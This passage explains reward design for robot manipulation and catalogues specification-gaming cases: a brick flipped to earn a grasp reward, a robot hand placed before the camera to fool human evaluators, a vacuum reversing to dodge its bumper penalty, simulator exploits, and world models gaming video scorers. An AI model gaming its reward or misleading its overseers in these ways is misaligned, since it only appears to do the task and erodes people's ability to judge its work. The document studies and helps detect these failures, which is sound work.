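None of the algorithms came close to finishing the task. The best episodes earned about 723 on average over three runs, against a target of 2,500. That total doesn't show how much the robot did, because it could have earned it by standing steadily and holding the first door almost open for about 650 steps, or by finishing two sub-tasks and making some progress on a third. One algorithm's average return was 212, about what a robot would earn by standing still.

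In another task, the humanoid hangs from a high bar and has to swing upside down, and letting go ends the episode. It learned to cling to the bar. Sferrazza and colleagues attribute this to algorithms that don't plan far enough ahead, so larger bonuses alone might not help.

### Reward machines

A reward machine is a diagram of a task's stages with a reward for each move between them. Camacho, Varley and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation*, built theirs from demonstrations. Detectors check yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the gripper is holding a block, and the combination of results identifies the current stage. The program then finds the smallest number of moves, n, from that stage to the goal and sets the stage's potential to γⁿ. It calculates the reward from these potentials using the usual potential-based formula.

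For the drawer and chair, the potentials with a discount factor of 0.7, the value used in one of their block-stacking tasks, are 0.49 at the start, 0.7 with the drawer shut and 1 with both jobs done. The rewards are then:

| What the robot does | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Shuts the drawer | 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.49 | 0 |
| Stays at the first stage | 0.7 × 0.49 − 0.49 | −0.147 |
| Reopens the drawer after shutting it | 0.7 × 0.49 − 0.7 | −0.357 |
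| Tucks the chair, with the drawer shut | 0.7 × 1 − 0.7 | 0 |

The best possible return is 0, and every delay or setback lowers it. There is no separate success reward, but the goal keeps its potential of 1 when the episode ends, which has the same effect.

Camacho and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm that had to place three coloured blocks in the right bins. The robot learned a good policy in 2,000 training steps, compared with 10,000 for one that received the same rewards without the current stage as an input. That is a fivefold gain, although the paper's summary gives it as sixfold. A robot that received the stage but only a sparse reward never learned the task well.

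A large part of the benefit therefore came from telling the robot which stage it was in. A simpler task was to stack one red block on another. Without the stage as an input, the robot often couldn't tell from the image whether to pick up a block or put one down.

Each action in these tests was a complete pick or placement, so one good action was enough to reach the next stage. A robot that sends small motor commands would need many actions per stage. Before reaching the drawer, it would receive −0.147 at each step whether it drove towards the drawer or away from it, so the method would also need a progress reward within each stage. It also relies on correct detectors, which Camacho and colleagues programmed by hand for the simulator.

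### A drawer reward, term by term

Gu and colleagues got much better results when they trained a separate policy, or skill, for each sub-task. Each skill has its own reward and its own failure conditions, which end the episode. The reward for opening a drawer has these parts:

| Term | Reward | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper moves nearer the handle | 2 per metre | Until the drawer is open |
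| Robot grasps the correct handle | 1 | At the grasp |
| Drawer moves nearer its 45 cm target | 2 per metre | While the robot holds the handle |
| Robot releases the handle | 1 | Once the drawer is open |
| Gripper moves nearer its resting position | 2 per metre | Once the drawer is open |
| Success | 2.5 | Drawer open, handle released, gripper within 15 cm of rest |
| Wrong handle, lost grip or leaving the area | −1 each | Ends the episode |
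| Moving the base | −0.004 × the size of the command | Every step |

The distance terms reward changes in distance, so the robot has no incentive to hover. The approach term has to stop once the drawer is open. Otherwise, moving the gripper half a metre away from the handle would incur a penalty of 1 and cancel the reward for letting go.

Opening the drawer the full 45 cm earns only 0.9, less than the grasp. This works if the robot receives the grasp reward only once, as assumed in the table, but the printed formula doesn't specify this. If the robot earned 1 at every step while it held the handle, it would earn more by holding on until time ran out. The trained robots did open drawers and move on, which suggests that they received the grasp reward only once.

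The failure conditions rule out several shortcuts. An episode also ends if the robot lets go too early, if an opened drawer slides back, or if the drawer moves 10 cm or more in one step. The robot then loses the rewards it could still have earned, including the 2.5 for success, but the formula has no separate penalty.

The reward for closing a drawer is almost the same but has no speed limit. Success requires the drawer to be within 10 cm of shut. A robot could therefore slam the drawer without penalty, or succeed with it still 9 cm open.

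### Errors between skills

Training skills separately makes each reward easier to design, but the skills then have to work in sequence. To tidy one object, the robot drives to it, picks it up, drives to its destination and puts it down, so tidying five objects takes 20 steps. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, the robot would finish the whole task only 36% of the time.

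In practice, each skill depends on the one before it, because it starts where that one stopped. In one example from Gu and colleagues, the robot parked between two drawers. A skill that could move only the arm then opened the wrong drawer, while a skill that could also move the base opened the right one. With arm-only skills, the robot completed 57.4% of long tasks in familiar room layouts and 31.1% in a new one. Letting the base move and rewarding the robot for reaching any suitable parking place raised these rates to 71.2% and 55.0%.

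One skill can also undo the result of another. For example, a robot driving through the kitchen might knock the fridge shut before it has put the food in. The arm-only system's success rate rose from 57.4% to 65.2% when Gu and colleagues added a collision penalty to its navigation reward. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) treat this as a safety issue in their survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, arguing that a robot can appear competent at each step while an early mistake goes unnoticed until a later contact with an object.

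The program also has to detect when a skill has finished. During training, Gu and colleagues could read the drawer's exact position from the simulator. In tests, they used a rule that a real robot could follow: the skill ends once the gripper has moved at least 30 cm from its resting position and come back to within 15 cm of it. The rule doesn't check the drawer, so a robot that reaches out, misses the handle and pulls its arm back will move on to the next skill with the drawer still shut. The robot had no incentive to exploit the rule because it wasn't used in training. If the same rule triggered a reward during training, the robot could learn to extend and retract its arm without opening the drawer.

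A detector that works from camera images can make similar mistakes. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a learned estimate of the current stage with progress within that stage. The gripper often fills only a small part of the image, so the detector can fail to tell whether the robot is holding the object. The method therefore adds a separate grasp check, along with safeguards for images unlike its training data.

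## Rewards that measure the wrong thing

A reward function uses measurements, such as the height of a brick or a person's opinion of a video clip, to score how well a robot is doing its task. Sometimes the robot learns to change the measurement without doing the task. In the known manipulation cases, the program measured the wrong point on an object, the robot's behavior led to a false sensor reading or a mistaken human judgment, or the simulator had a fault. A robot may also do the task but cause damage that the reward ignores.

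Many of these cases appear in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a list that the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna maintains. A public copy has roughly 60 entries, but fewer than a dozen involve a robot or simulated agent handling an object. Many of the others come from video games and simulated evolution.

### The upside-down brick

In Popov and colleagues' *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), a simulated arm with three fingers had to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 simulated seconds. The robot learned nothing from a sparse reward for stacked bricks, so the researchers added rewards for the earlier stages:

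| Stage | What the program measures | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Distance from the fingers to the first brick | Up to 0.125 |
| Grasping | Whether the first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Carrying | Distance from the first brick to its place on the second | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Stacking | Whether the first brick is in place on the second | 1 |

The program checks the brick's height rather than the fingers' grip, on the assumption that the brick can be that high only if the arm is holding it.

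While designing the reward, Popov and colleagues found that the robot flipped the brick over instead of picking it up. They attribute this to a grasp reward calculated from "the wrong reference point on the brick". They don't specify the point, but Krakovna and colleagues identify it as the bottom face, which ends up on top when the brick is flipped.

Suppose the brick is 2 cm tall and the robot earns the grasp reward once the bottom face is 1.5 cm above the table (both numbers are invented). Flipping the brick raises that face from 0 to 2 cm, so the robot earns the reward. The brick's centre is 1 cm above the table before and after the flip, so the robot would have earned nothing if the program had measured the centre instead.

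Later accounts disagree about how the reward worked. Krakovna and colleagues wrote that the agent earned reward for the height of the bottom face, which suggests that a higher brick earned more. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes a threshold, and the original paper supports this account. Its grasp reward is a fixed 0.25, and the formula in its appendix is a yes-or-no test of whether the brick is high enough. The paper gives only the final reward, so the faulty reward may have used a different threshold.

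With a fixed reward, the robot earns the full grasp reward by flipping the brick, whereas a reward proportional to height would give it more for lifting the brick well off the table than for flipping it.

Stacking the bricks would probably have earned more than flipping one, even under the faulty reward. With the published reward values and no discounting, a robot that flips the brick at step 10 and leaves it flipped earns 0.25 on each of the remaining 140 steps, or 35 in total. A robot that stacks the bricks by step 50 earns at least 100. But a robot is much more likely to flip a brick by accident than to stack one, so it can settle on flipping before it discovers the larger reward.

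### Two more failures, and a misprint

Popov and colleagues mention two other failures. In one, the robot learned a grip unsuitable for stacking because the reward didn't depend on how it held the brick. In the other, it didn't stack the bricks because the grasp reward stopped before the stacking reward began.

A short gap between rewards can have this effect. Suppose the robot is holding the brick just above the second one, with 100 steps left, and earning 0.5 per step. If it keeps holding the brick, it earns 50. If it lowers the brick, it earns nothing for five steps and then 1 per step for the other 95. But if the brick falls off and the robot can't recover it, the robot earns nothing more. Lowering the brick therefore earns more on average only if it succeeds in more than about 53% of attempts.

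The published formula for the full reward also uses the wrong distance. While the robot carries the first brick, the reward should depend on the distance between the two bricks, as the paper explains elsewhere, but the formula uses the distance between the first brick and the robot's hand. As written, it would give almost the full 0.5 to a robot that held the brick anywhere above the threshold. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the trained robot stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 tests.

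Popov and colleagues don't describe how they fixed the flipping. Their published test for stacking measures the position of a point near the centre of the first brick relative to the second. It doesn't check which way up the first brick is, so an upside-down brick might pass if the tolerance were wide enough. Krakovna and colleagues suggest requiring the first brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick.

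Another solution is to start training episodes at random points along successful attempts, which removes the need for a grasp reward. When Popov and colleagues did this, the robot learned the whole task from the sparse stacking reward within a million steps.

### Other poor substitutes for the task

*Specification Gaming Examples* lists a similar error from a 2008 paper by Krčah, who wanted to evolve simulated creatures that could jump. The program scored each creature by the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. The creatures grew a long vertical pole and flipped over, which raised that block without a jump.

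In another entry, from a 2017 blog post on evolving stable strategies, a simulated four-legged robot had to carry a ball on its back. The robot let the ball drop into a leg joint and wriggled across the floor with the ball held there. The score apparently depended on whether the ball fell to the ground, not on whether it stayed on the robot's back.

The other entry comes from a 2018 project on the website of Unity, which makes game-development software. A simulated pancake-making robot threw the pancake as high as possible to keep it off the ground for longer. Ignoring air resistance, a pancake that slips out of a pan 1 m above the floor lands after 0.45 seconds, while one thrown 5 m above the pan lands after about 2.1 seconds. Keeping the pancake in the pan would bring even more reward, so throwing it mainly helps a robot that can't do that. The list doesn't give a fix for either case.

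A generous tolerance can also allow the robot to stop in a useless position. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026), an AI agent developed robot skills over 123 rounds. The test for reaching a target accepted any position within a sphere around it, and the agent learned to park the robot exactly on the sphere's surface. If a sphere around a drawer handle had a radius of 10 cm, for example, a gripper 10 cm above the handle would pass the test but not be ready to grasp it.

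The same project had its first task successes in round 78, when the robot had to put an object in a sink. In later rounds, the same program succeeded mostly by accident, when an object the robot had released fell in. These accidents were not specification gaming, but if a training algorithm rewarded them, the robot could learn to drop objects near the sink instead of placing them in it.

### A hand in front of the camera

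A designer can avoid writing a formula for grasping by asking people to judge whether the robot has grasped the object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which describes joint work by Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, explains how this works:

1. The robot starts by acting at random.
2. A person watches two short video clips of its behaviour and picks the one that comes closer to the goal.
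3. The program fits a reward function to the person's choices.
4. The robot trains on that reward, while the program asks about more pairs of clips, especially those where it is least certain which one is better.

In one test, a simulated robot had to grasp an object. Instead, it placed its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping the object. Dharna and colleagues point out that the evaluators saw the scene from a single viewpoint, which made the gap between hand and object hard to judge.

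Suppose the object is 1 m from the camera and the hand is directly between them, 80 cm from the camera. The hand covers the object in the image even though they are 20 cm apart. The only clue to the gap may be that the hand looks 25% larger than it would at the object's distance. A second camera at the side would show the gap.

The robot that OpenAI describes as tricking the evaluators needn't have understood what they could see. If clips with the hand in front of the object won more comparisons, the learned reward would favour that position, and trial and error would lead the robot there. The way the program selects clips for comparison could make the mistake last longer, because once it predicts with little uncertainty that the position is good, it is less likely to select clips of that position again.

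The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the human evaluators judge depth. They didn't change the learning algorithm. Krakovna and colleagues also suggest collecting more feedback to correct a learned reward once a robot has started to exploit it.

Dharna and colleagues include this case among their examples of AI bypassing human oversight. Their collection is known for firsthand accounts, but they took this one from OpenAI's announcement. None of the new accounts in their chapter on exploited rewards and environments involves a robot arm or hand moving an object.

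### Sensors and classifiers with blind spots

A robot can also exploit gaps in what a sensor detects, as when the cleaning robot covered dirt with a rug. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists a case, traced to a social media post, in which the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded it for speed and, to discourage collisions, penalised it for hitting its bumper sensors. The robot learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on the back, so collisions there were not penalised.

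The list includes no fix. A rear bumper would let the vacuum cleaner detect collisions while reversing. Rewarding only forward movement would stop it from driving backwards to avoid the penalty, but also from reversing when it needed to. A tidying robot could have the same problem if its collision penalty relied on a sensor in its base, because it would not be penalised for hitting the furniture with its elbow.

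Programs that judge success can also be wrong. Another entry, traced to a 2019 article by Singh, describes a robot that had to push a green object onto a red marker. Its reward came from a classifier, a program trained on images to distinguish success from failure. The robot moved its arm in a peculiar way and the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0, although the object was not on the marker. The training images had included no failures of this kind. Adding such images, labelled as failures, might fix this case, but the robot might then find another arrangement that the training images did not cover.

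### The table that moved with the block

In another entry in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a simulated arm that had to slide a block to a target position on a table learned to move the table instead. The entry cites a user's 2018 GitHub bug report about FetchPush, one of OpenAI's simulated robot tasks. The arm had trained with hindsight relabelling, which treats failed attempts as successes at a different goal.

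The entry doesn't explain the cause, but this behavior would be possible if the simulated table could move and the program measured the target's position relative to the room instead of the table. The robot could then move a block 10 cm to its target by dragging the table 10 cm. Fixing the table to the floor would prevent this. Attaching the target to the table would also prevent it, because the target would then move with the block.

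Measuring positions relative to the table isn't always safer. If a tidying robot earns reward for reducing the distance between a chair and a table, it can move the table instead of the chair. Specifying the chair's final position in the room would prevent this, but that position would be wrong if someone had moved the table before the robot started. Keeping the distance reward and adding a penalty for moving the table would handle both situations.

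Dharna and colleagues separate exploits of the reward from exploits of the environment because fixing the first usually means changing the reward, and fixing the second usually means correcting the environment. They acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy. The moving table could count as either, since a designer could fix it by changing the simulator or the reward.

### A sensor that stayed on

A sparse reward does not protect against simulator faults. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (Le Paine and colleagues, 2019) describes a task in which a simulated agent had to reach a large apple in the next room. The door stayed open only while a block touched a sensor on the wall. The intended solution was to stack two blocks so that one rested against the sensor, then walk through.

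The agent found that pressing a block against the sensor in a precise way kept the sensor active after the block stopped touching it. The agent could then walk through without stacking anything. It had trained with 100 demonstrations in which three people stacked the blocks as intended, but this did not prevent the exploit either.

The agent did reach the apple, so the reward was correct in that sense. A success check based only on reaching the apple would have passed every such attempt. The researchers could detect the problem only by looking at how the agent had opened the door.

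Dharna and colleagues describe similar faults in a simulated game of hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps. One team learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle to force it through the wall, out of the other team's reach. The other team learned to stand on a box and move it around the room, because the simulator let agents propel themselves even when they were off the ground.

### A disabled gripper that still grasped

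Some exploits break a constraint that the designer believed was secure. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which a robot arm moved a small box on a table. Ecarlat and colleagues used an evolutionary search program to find as many ways as possible of moving the box to different places. In a follow-up, they disabled the gripper so that it couldn't open or close, expecting the arm to push the box around clumsily.

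Instead, the search found a way to grasp the box. The arm pushed the box towards its base, moved the gripper closer and then swept the gripper quickly across the table. The impact forced the fingers open around the box, and the arm could then carry it to many positions.

The box did reach those positions, so the score was accurate. The mistake was assuming that a disabled gripper couldn't grasp. Whether the result is a failure depends on why the gripper was disabled. Finding a way to grasp would be welcome if the motor had broken, but harmful if the designer had locked the fingers to protect them. Lehman and colleagues did not report a repair.

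They also describe an older case in which a simulator fault made the task harder. In 1996, Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving controllers for a simulated arm that had to reach a point in mid-air. After they changed the simulator, evolution took five times as long as before, which led them to discover that the arm's main motor was completely disabled. The arm was turning by moving its elbow slowly away from the target and then whipping it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round.

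Krakovna and colleagues argue that such faults stem from a mistaken assumption about the environment, which can also happen outside a simulator, including with real robots. Dharna and colleagues give an example with real electronics. Bird and Layzell used evolutionary search to design a circuit to generate a steady 25 kHz signal. The winning circuit earned a near-perfect score by acting as a radio and amplifying signals from nearby computers.

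### Damage that costs nothing

In all but a few of these cases, the robot failed to do the task. A reward can also measure the task correctly and leave out everything else the designer cares about. DeepMind (2017) gives the example of a robot that has to put a vase of flowers on a table without breaking the vase or spilling the water. If the reward depends only on the vase's position, the robot gets the same reward whether or not it spills the water.

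Discounting gives a higher return for faster progress, as it did for the robot that rammed the furniture. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each centimetre it closes a drawer that is 30 cm open. Each step lasts 0.1 seconds and the discount factor is 0.99. The table shows the return at three constant speeds, first without a speed penalty and then with one. The penalty at each step is a weight times v², where v is the speed in centimetres per step.

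| Speed | No penalty | Weight 0.015 | Weight 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm per step (0.1 m/s) | 26.0 | 25.6 | 22.1 |
| 3 cm per step (0.3 m/s) | 28.7 | 27.4 | 15.8 |
| 10 cm per step (1 m/s) | 29.7 | 25.2 | −14.9 |

Without a penalty, the robot gets the most reward by slamming the drawer. At 1 m/s, the drawer hits the cabinet with 100 times as much energy as at 0.1 m/s.

With the smaller penalty, closing the drawer gently earns more than slamming it, but closing it at 0.3 m/s earns even more. That is three times the gentle speed and gives the drawer nine times the kinetic energy. A designer who compared only the gentle close and the slam might miss this and conclude that the penalty was large enough. With the larger penalty, the gentle speed earns the most of the three.

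A speed penalty covers only one kind of damage. The robot could still scratch the drawer front, crush something inside or knock a glass off the counter. The designer has to anticipate each of these and measure it separately. A general penalty for disturbing other objects would cover more cases, but it could discourage useful actions such as moving a chair out of the way.

These side effects are easy to miss because the robot passes its success check. For example, under Gu and colleagues' reward for closing a drawer, a robot that slams it would have a high return and a high success rate.

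### Why the lists give no rate

Collections of anecdotes show that these failures happen and help explain why, but they don't show how often. Dharna and colleagues asked researchers for stories of AI surprising its creators, especially in ways that might seem unsafe, but did not ask how many reward functions had worked as intended. Their 26 accounts therefore can't support their conclusion that unexpected behaviour is commonplace, although Dharna and colleagues also report that most experienced developers expect reward functions to have loopholes.

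The lists probably also leave out many cases. Popov and colleagues mention all three of their reward failures in a single sentence, and other researchers may fix a faulty reward without reporting it. Exploits that are amusing on video are more likely to be listed than minor faults, such as a robot closing drawers slightly too fast.

The entries also concern different kinds of system. The disabled gripper and the ball in the leg joint came from evolutionary search, while the upside-down brick came from reinforcement learning. To estimate how often specification gaming occurs in robot manipulation, researchers would need to choose a set of reward functions in advance, train robots on all of them and inspect the behaviour of every robot, including those that passed their success checks.

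### Signs in the training logs

The total return is a poor guide to these exploits because it usually rises as the robot learns them. Logs are more useful if they record each reward term separately, along with measurements that the reward doesn't use. The table lists the exploits discussed so far, plus false scores from learned progress models. Published accounts rarely include logs, so most of the signs in the table are inferred from how each exploit works. They are good reasons to watch videos of the robot, but they don't prove that it has found an exploit. A robot that hovers beside a drawer, for example, may not have learned to push it yet.

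| Exploit | Likely signs in the logs |
|---|---|
| Opening and closing the same drawer | The drawer's total movement is much greater than its initial opening; longer episodes bring higher returns |
| Hovering near an object | The approach reward is high and steady, but the object doesn't move; episodes run to the time limit |
| Waiting just short of success or the next stage | Progress levels off just below a threshold; few episodes succeed |
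| Crashing to escape penalties | Episodes become shorter while the return rises |
| Skipping a stage | The robot earns later rewards without the expected contact or grasp |
| Repeating a stage for its bonus | The same bonus appears more than once in an episode |
| Exploiting the wrong reference point | The grasp reward rises without finger contact, or the object's centre barely moves |
| Fooling a sensor or judge | The score rises, but a second sensor, camera angle or judge finds no improvement |
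| Earning a false progress score | The estimated progress rises while the object's measured position stays the same |
| Exploiting a simulator fault | Fixed objects move, objects overlap or speeds are impossible; success disappears in another simulator |
| Breaking an unwritten constraint | Joints move or forces occur that the designer thought were impossible |
| Causing damage that the reward ignores | Return and success look normal, but impact speeds, contact forces or movements of other objects increase |
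| Tampering with the reward | The recorded reward differs from one recalculated from saved states on a separate computer |

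## Progress rewards learned from video or written by language models

A simulator provides the exact position of a drawer, so a few lines of code can reward every centimetre of closing. A real robot usually has only camera images and readings from its own joints. A designer could fit position sensors to the drawers and chairs in a laboratory, but not to everything in people's kitchens. Many designers therefore compute rewards with a progress model, which estimates from images or video how far a task has advanced.

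Progress also depends on what happened earlier, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so a clear image isn't always enough to estimate it correctly. A robot that has to put away several objects looks nearly the same when it picks up the second object as when it picked up the first, although it is further along the second time.

### Four sources of a progress reward

In a July 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues sort the methods by where the reward comes from. The table shows each method applied to closing a drawer.

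| Source | How it produces a reward | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned vision-language model | Compares the image with the words "a closed drawer", or asks the model whether the task is complete and uses the probability of the answer "true" | The score reflects resemblance to a description and often needs rescaling |
| Order of frames in demonstrations | Learns that later frames are closer to the goal | Progress may not rise steadily with time |
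| Model tuned to judge progress | Trains on videos paired with scores, such as "70% complete", or with comparisons | Errors in the labels carry over to the model |
| Code written by a language model | Calculates the reward from the drawer's position | The code needs readings that real robots often lack |

These methods overlap, because the labels for a tuned model often come from the order of frames. Some models compare two images, such as the scene before and after a push, instead of scoring one. Comparing images is easier than estimating an exact percentage, but small errors build up when a program adds many comparisons.

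Large models can also be too slow to judge every step. Zhang and colleagues suggest using a small model for frequent updates and a large one only at important transitions or when the estimate is uncertain.

### When elapsed time passes for progress

Suppose a person takes 20 seconds to show a robot how to close a drawer: 6 seconds to reach it, 10 to push it shut and 4 to withdraw the arm. A progress model trained on such videos can go wrong as follows:

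1. The program labels each frame by its place in the video. The frame at 6 seconds gets 0.3, and the frame at 16 seconds, when the drawer shuts, gets 0.8.
2. The model learns to predict these labels from anything that changes steadily during the demonstrations. The drawer's position does, but so does the arm's, and the arm may fill more of the image.
3. In successful demonstrations, the arm and the drawer move together. The model can therefore be accurate on new demonstrations even if it relies mostly on the arm.
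4. During reinforcement learning, the robot tries movements that nobody demonstrated. In one attempt, its gripper slips past the drawer and completes the usual motion in empty air. The model has no examples of this and may still give a score of 0.8.
5. The training algorithm makes that movement more likely because it earned a high reward.

Many progress models share this weakness. In *DrS*, Mu and colleagues warn that when a reward is trained only on a fixed set of recordings, a robot can easily exploit it by reaching a state outside the set that receives the wrong score.

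Training on demonstrations labeled by time can also bring back an approach reward that the designer deliberately left out. In this example, reaching the drawer is worth 0.3 and withdrawing the arm is worth 0.2, so half of the total reward is for moving the arm while the drawer stays still.

*GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, 2026) detects the objects in each frame, masks the robot and gives extra weight to objects that have moved. The reward rises as the arrangement of objects becomes more like the one at the end of the demonstrations. Moving the gripper towards a drawer therefore earns nothing until the drawer moves, as in ReLMoGen's tidying tasks.

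Some arrangements look close to the goal without meeting it, so Protopapa and colleagues added a bonus that depends on a separate success classifier. Their full system also divides each long task into stages and trains a policy for each stage. It averaged 74.4% success on four long simulated tasks, about 25 percentage points more than a hand-written reward that had access to the simulator's data.

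### SARM: stages and rewound videos

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SARM*, built a progress model for folding T-shirts. People take very different amounts of time to flatten a crumpled shirt, so labels based on time gave a fully flattened shirt anything from 0.2 to 0.8. To make the labels consistent, annotators marked where each stage of a demonstration began and ended. The program then gave each stage a fixed share of the total progress, equal to its average share of the time:

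progress = share of all finished stages + share of current stage × fraction of current stage elapsed

If flattening takes 40% of the time on average, a flattened shirt always gets a label of 0.4. Time still determines the labels within a stage, so halfway through a folding stage worth 0.3, the label is 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55.

SARM predicts the current stage and then the progress within it. Its training data also include rewound clips, in which a video runs forwards and then partly backwards. These clips give the model examples of progress being undone, which successful demonstrations rarely contain.

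Chen and colleagues tested SARM on unseen demonstrations and on 36 recorded attempts by a real robot, of which 12 succeeded, 12 partly succeeded and 12 failed. The table compares SARM with a version trained without rewound clips and with two earlier models, ReWiND and VLC. ReWiND uses rewound clips but labels frames by time, and VLC learns to give later frames higher scores.

| Model | Squared error on demonstrations | Successes recognised | Partial successes recognised | Failures recognised |
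|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM | 0.009 | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| SARM without rewound clips | 0.008 | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| ReWiND | 0.019 | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| VLC | 0.083 | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

A designer who compared the versions only on demonstrations would have chosen the one without rewound clips, which missed a quarter of the failures. When the robot unloaded dishes, both versions had an error of 0.013 on demonstrations, but SARM recognised 11 of 12 failures with rewound clips and 8 without them.

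Chen and colleagues used SARM mainly to choose which parts of human demonstrations a robot should imitate. They gave more weight to sections in which the estimated progress rose. The robot then folded a flattened shirt in 10 of 12 tests and a crumpled one in 8 of 12. A robot that imitated all the same data equally folded the flattened shirt in 1 test and the crumpled one in none.

Imitation is an easier test of a progress model than reinforcement learning, because the recordings are fixed and the robot can't produce new behaviour that the model wrongly scores as progress. The folding results therefore do not show that a robot trained to maximise SARM's score would fold shirts. Chen and colleagues also used SARM as a reward for reinforcement learning in a simulated pick-and-place task.

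### RARM: no reward for an uncertain match

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RARM*, designed a progress reward specifically for reinforcement learning. It needs one successful demonstration of the task. The underlying model learns from general videos to judge whether two five-frame clips show the same kind of change, and its training includes reversed clips as mismatches. The reward then works like this:

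1. The program compares the robot's latest clip with every clip in the demonstration and finds the best match.
2. The matching clip's place in the demonstration becomes the new progress estimate. If the best match is halfway through, the estimate is 0.5.
3. If the match is weaker than a threshold, the program ignores it and keeps the previous estimate.
4. The robot earns 1 if the estimate is higher than any earlier one in the episode, and 0 otherwise.

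The robot can't collect extra reward by repeatedly opening and closing a drawer, because it earns nothing for returning to a level it has already reached. It also loses nothing for undoing its work. In simulation, Yang and colleagues added the task's success signal to every reward they compared, so finishing the task still earned extra reward.

The last step gives any advance a reward of 1, whatever its size, so the formula may favour slow movement. A robot that moves through 20 levels one at a time earns 20, while a faster robot that skips every other level earns 10. The number of levels still limits the total reward.

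Yang and colleagues compared the rewards that several models gave to one successful and one failed attempt at folding cloth. For every model, they counted a reward of 1 each time its estimate reached a new high. The failed attempt earned half as much as the successful one with RARM, and between 82% and 97% as much with four other models. When the researchers removed RARM's confidence threshold, the failed attempt earned about 1.89 times as much as the successful one. This comparison supports using the threshold, but it covers only one pair of attempts.

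The real-robot results are stronger evidence that RARM helps robots learn. Each robot started with the same pretrained policy and practised for 90 attempts with one of three rewards. RoboMeter is a progress model based on a vision-language model. The table gives the number of successes in 30 tests.

| Task | Before practice | Sparse reward | RoboMeter | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
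| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Pass an object between two arms | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

On the passing task, the robot learned less from RoboMeter's dense reward than from a plain success signal. Yang and colleagues attribute this to unreliable progress estimates. A learned dense reward can therefore be worse than a sparse one.

RARM has trouble with repeated stages, because a clip of a robot tucking in its second chair may match the part of the demonstration that shows the first. It can also miss details that are hard to see, such as a loose grip.

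### RoboLongR: closing an empty drawer

A robot told to put an object in a drawer has to open the drawer, put the object inside and close it. If it closes the empty drawer, the final image looks just like success. In *RoboLongR*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a progress model to take account of such missing steps.

They cut successful demonstrations into segments and swapped two segments, for example so that the drawer closes before the object goes in. Every frame from the first misplaced segment onward gets a progress label of 0. The model also has a memory that carries information from earlier in the episode, so its score for a closed drawer can depend on whether the object went in first. It has no explicit list of required steps and has to learn them from the order of events.

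Chen and colleagues tested this on 180 unseen demonstrations, each paired with a version with segments swapped. RoboLongR gave the correct version a higher average score in 90% of pairs and ReWiND in 55%, barely better than chance. Yet the two models were about equally accurate on the correct demonstrations, with squared errors of 0.023 and 0.021.

Swapping segments creates abrupt cuts, and a model could learn to penalise the cuts instead of the wrong order. To check this, the researchers also replaced segments with matching ones from other demonstrations, which kept the order correct. These edits lowered RoboLongR's average score by only 0.05, compared with 0.40 for swapped segments. The cuts in the two kinds of video were not exactly alike, so the check doesn't fully rule out that the model was penalising cuts.

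RoboLongR also corrects its reward during training. If a robot fails the task after scoring above 0.65, the program flags the attempt. After three flagged attempts in a row, it trains the model to give lower scores throughout all three. This can catch reward errors that appear only once a robot has started to exploit them, but it requires a reliable success check. It can also penalise useful work. A robot that opens the drawer and puts the object inside, but fails to close the drawer, may get lower scores for the two steps it completed.

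On 18 long simulated tasks, robots trained with RoboLongR succeeded 31.8% of the time, compared with 22.6% for ReWiND and 6.8% for a sparse reward. RoboLongR's success rate fell to 24.3% without the swapped segments and to 28.4% without the corrections. With RoboLongR, a real robot put the object in the drawer and closed it in 7 of 10 tests, compared with 2 of 10 with ReWiND.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can still favour a long, unfinished attempt over an early success. The robot earns its progress score at every step and gets no bonus for finishing, and success ends the episode. With their discount factor of 0.99, a robot that holds a score of 0.9 for 400 steps earns about 88, while one that finishes straight away earns at most 1. The corrections should eventually lower the 0.9 score, but a robot that kept its score at 0.64 would earn about 63 over the same 400 steps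 without ever triggering a correction.

### High scores for videos of failed tasks

A learned reward can also go wrong when the agent produces video instead of moving a robot. In *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a world model, which generates video of what would happen if a robot carried out an instruction. They used two general-purpose models to score its videos and reported four kinds of reward hacking.

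| Pattern | Requested task | What is wrong with the video | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual occlusion | Move a red can and a silver can apart | Blur, shadow or an obstruction hides physical defects | 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality |
| Motion degradation | Hold a sofa cushion and adjust its position | The robot barely moves | 2.76 out of 5 for following the instruction |
| Background simplification | Move a green object towards a tray | The surroundings have lost detail, which leaves less to get wrong | 0.80 out of 1 for visual quality |
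| Physical invalidation | Open a cardboard tissue box with two arms | The scene breaks physical laws but superficially fits the instruction | 3.0 out of 5 for physics |

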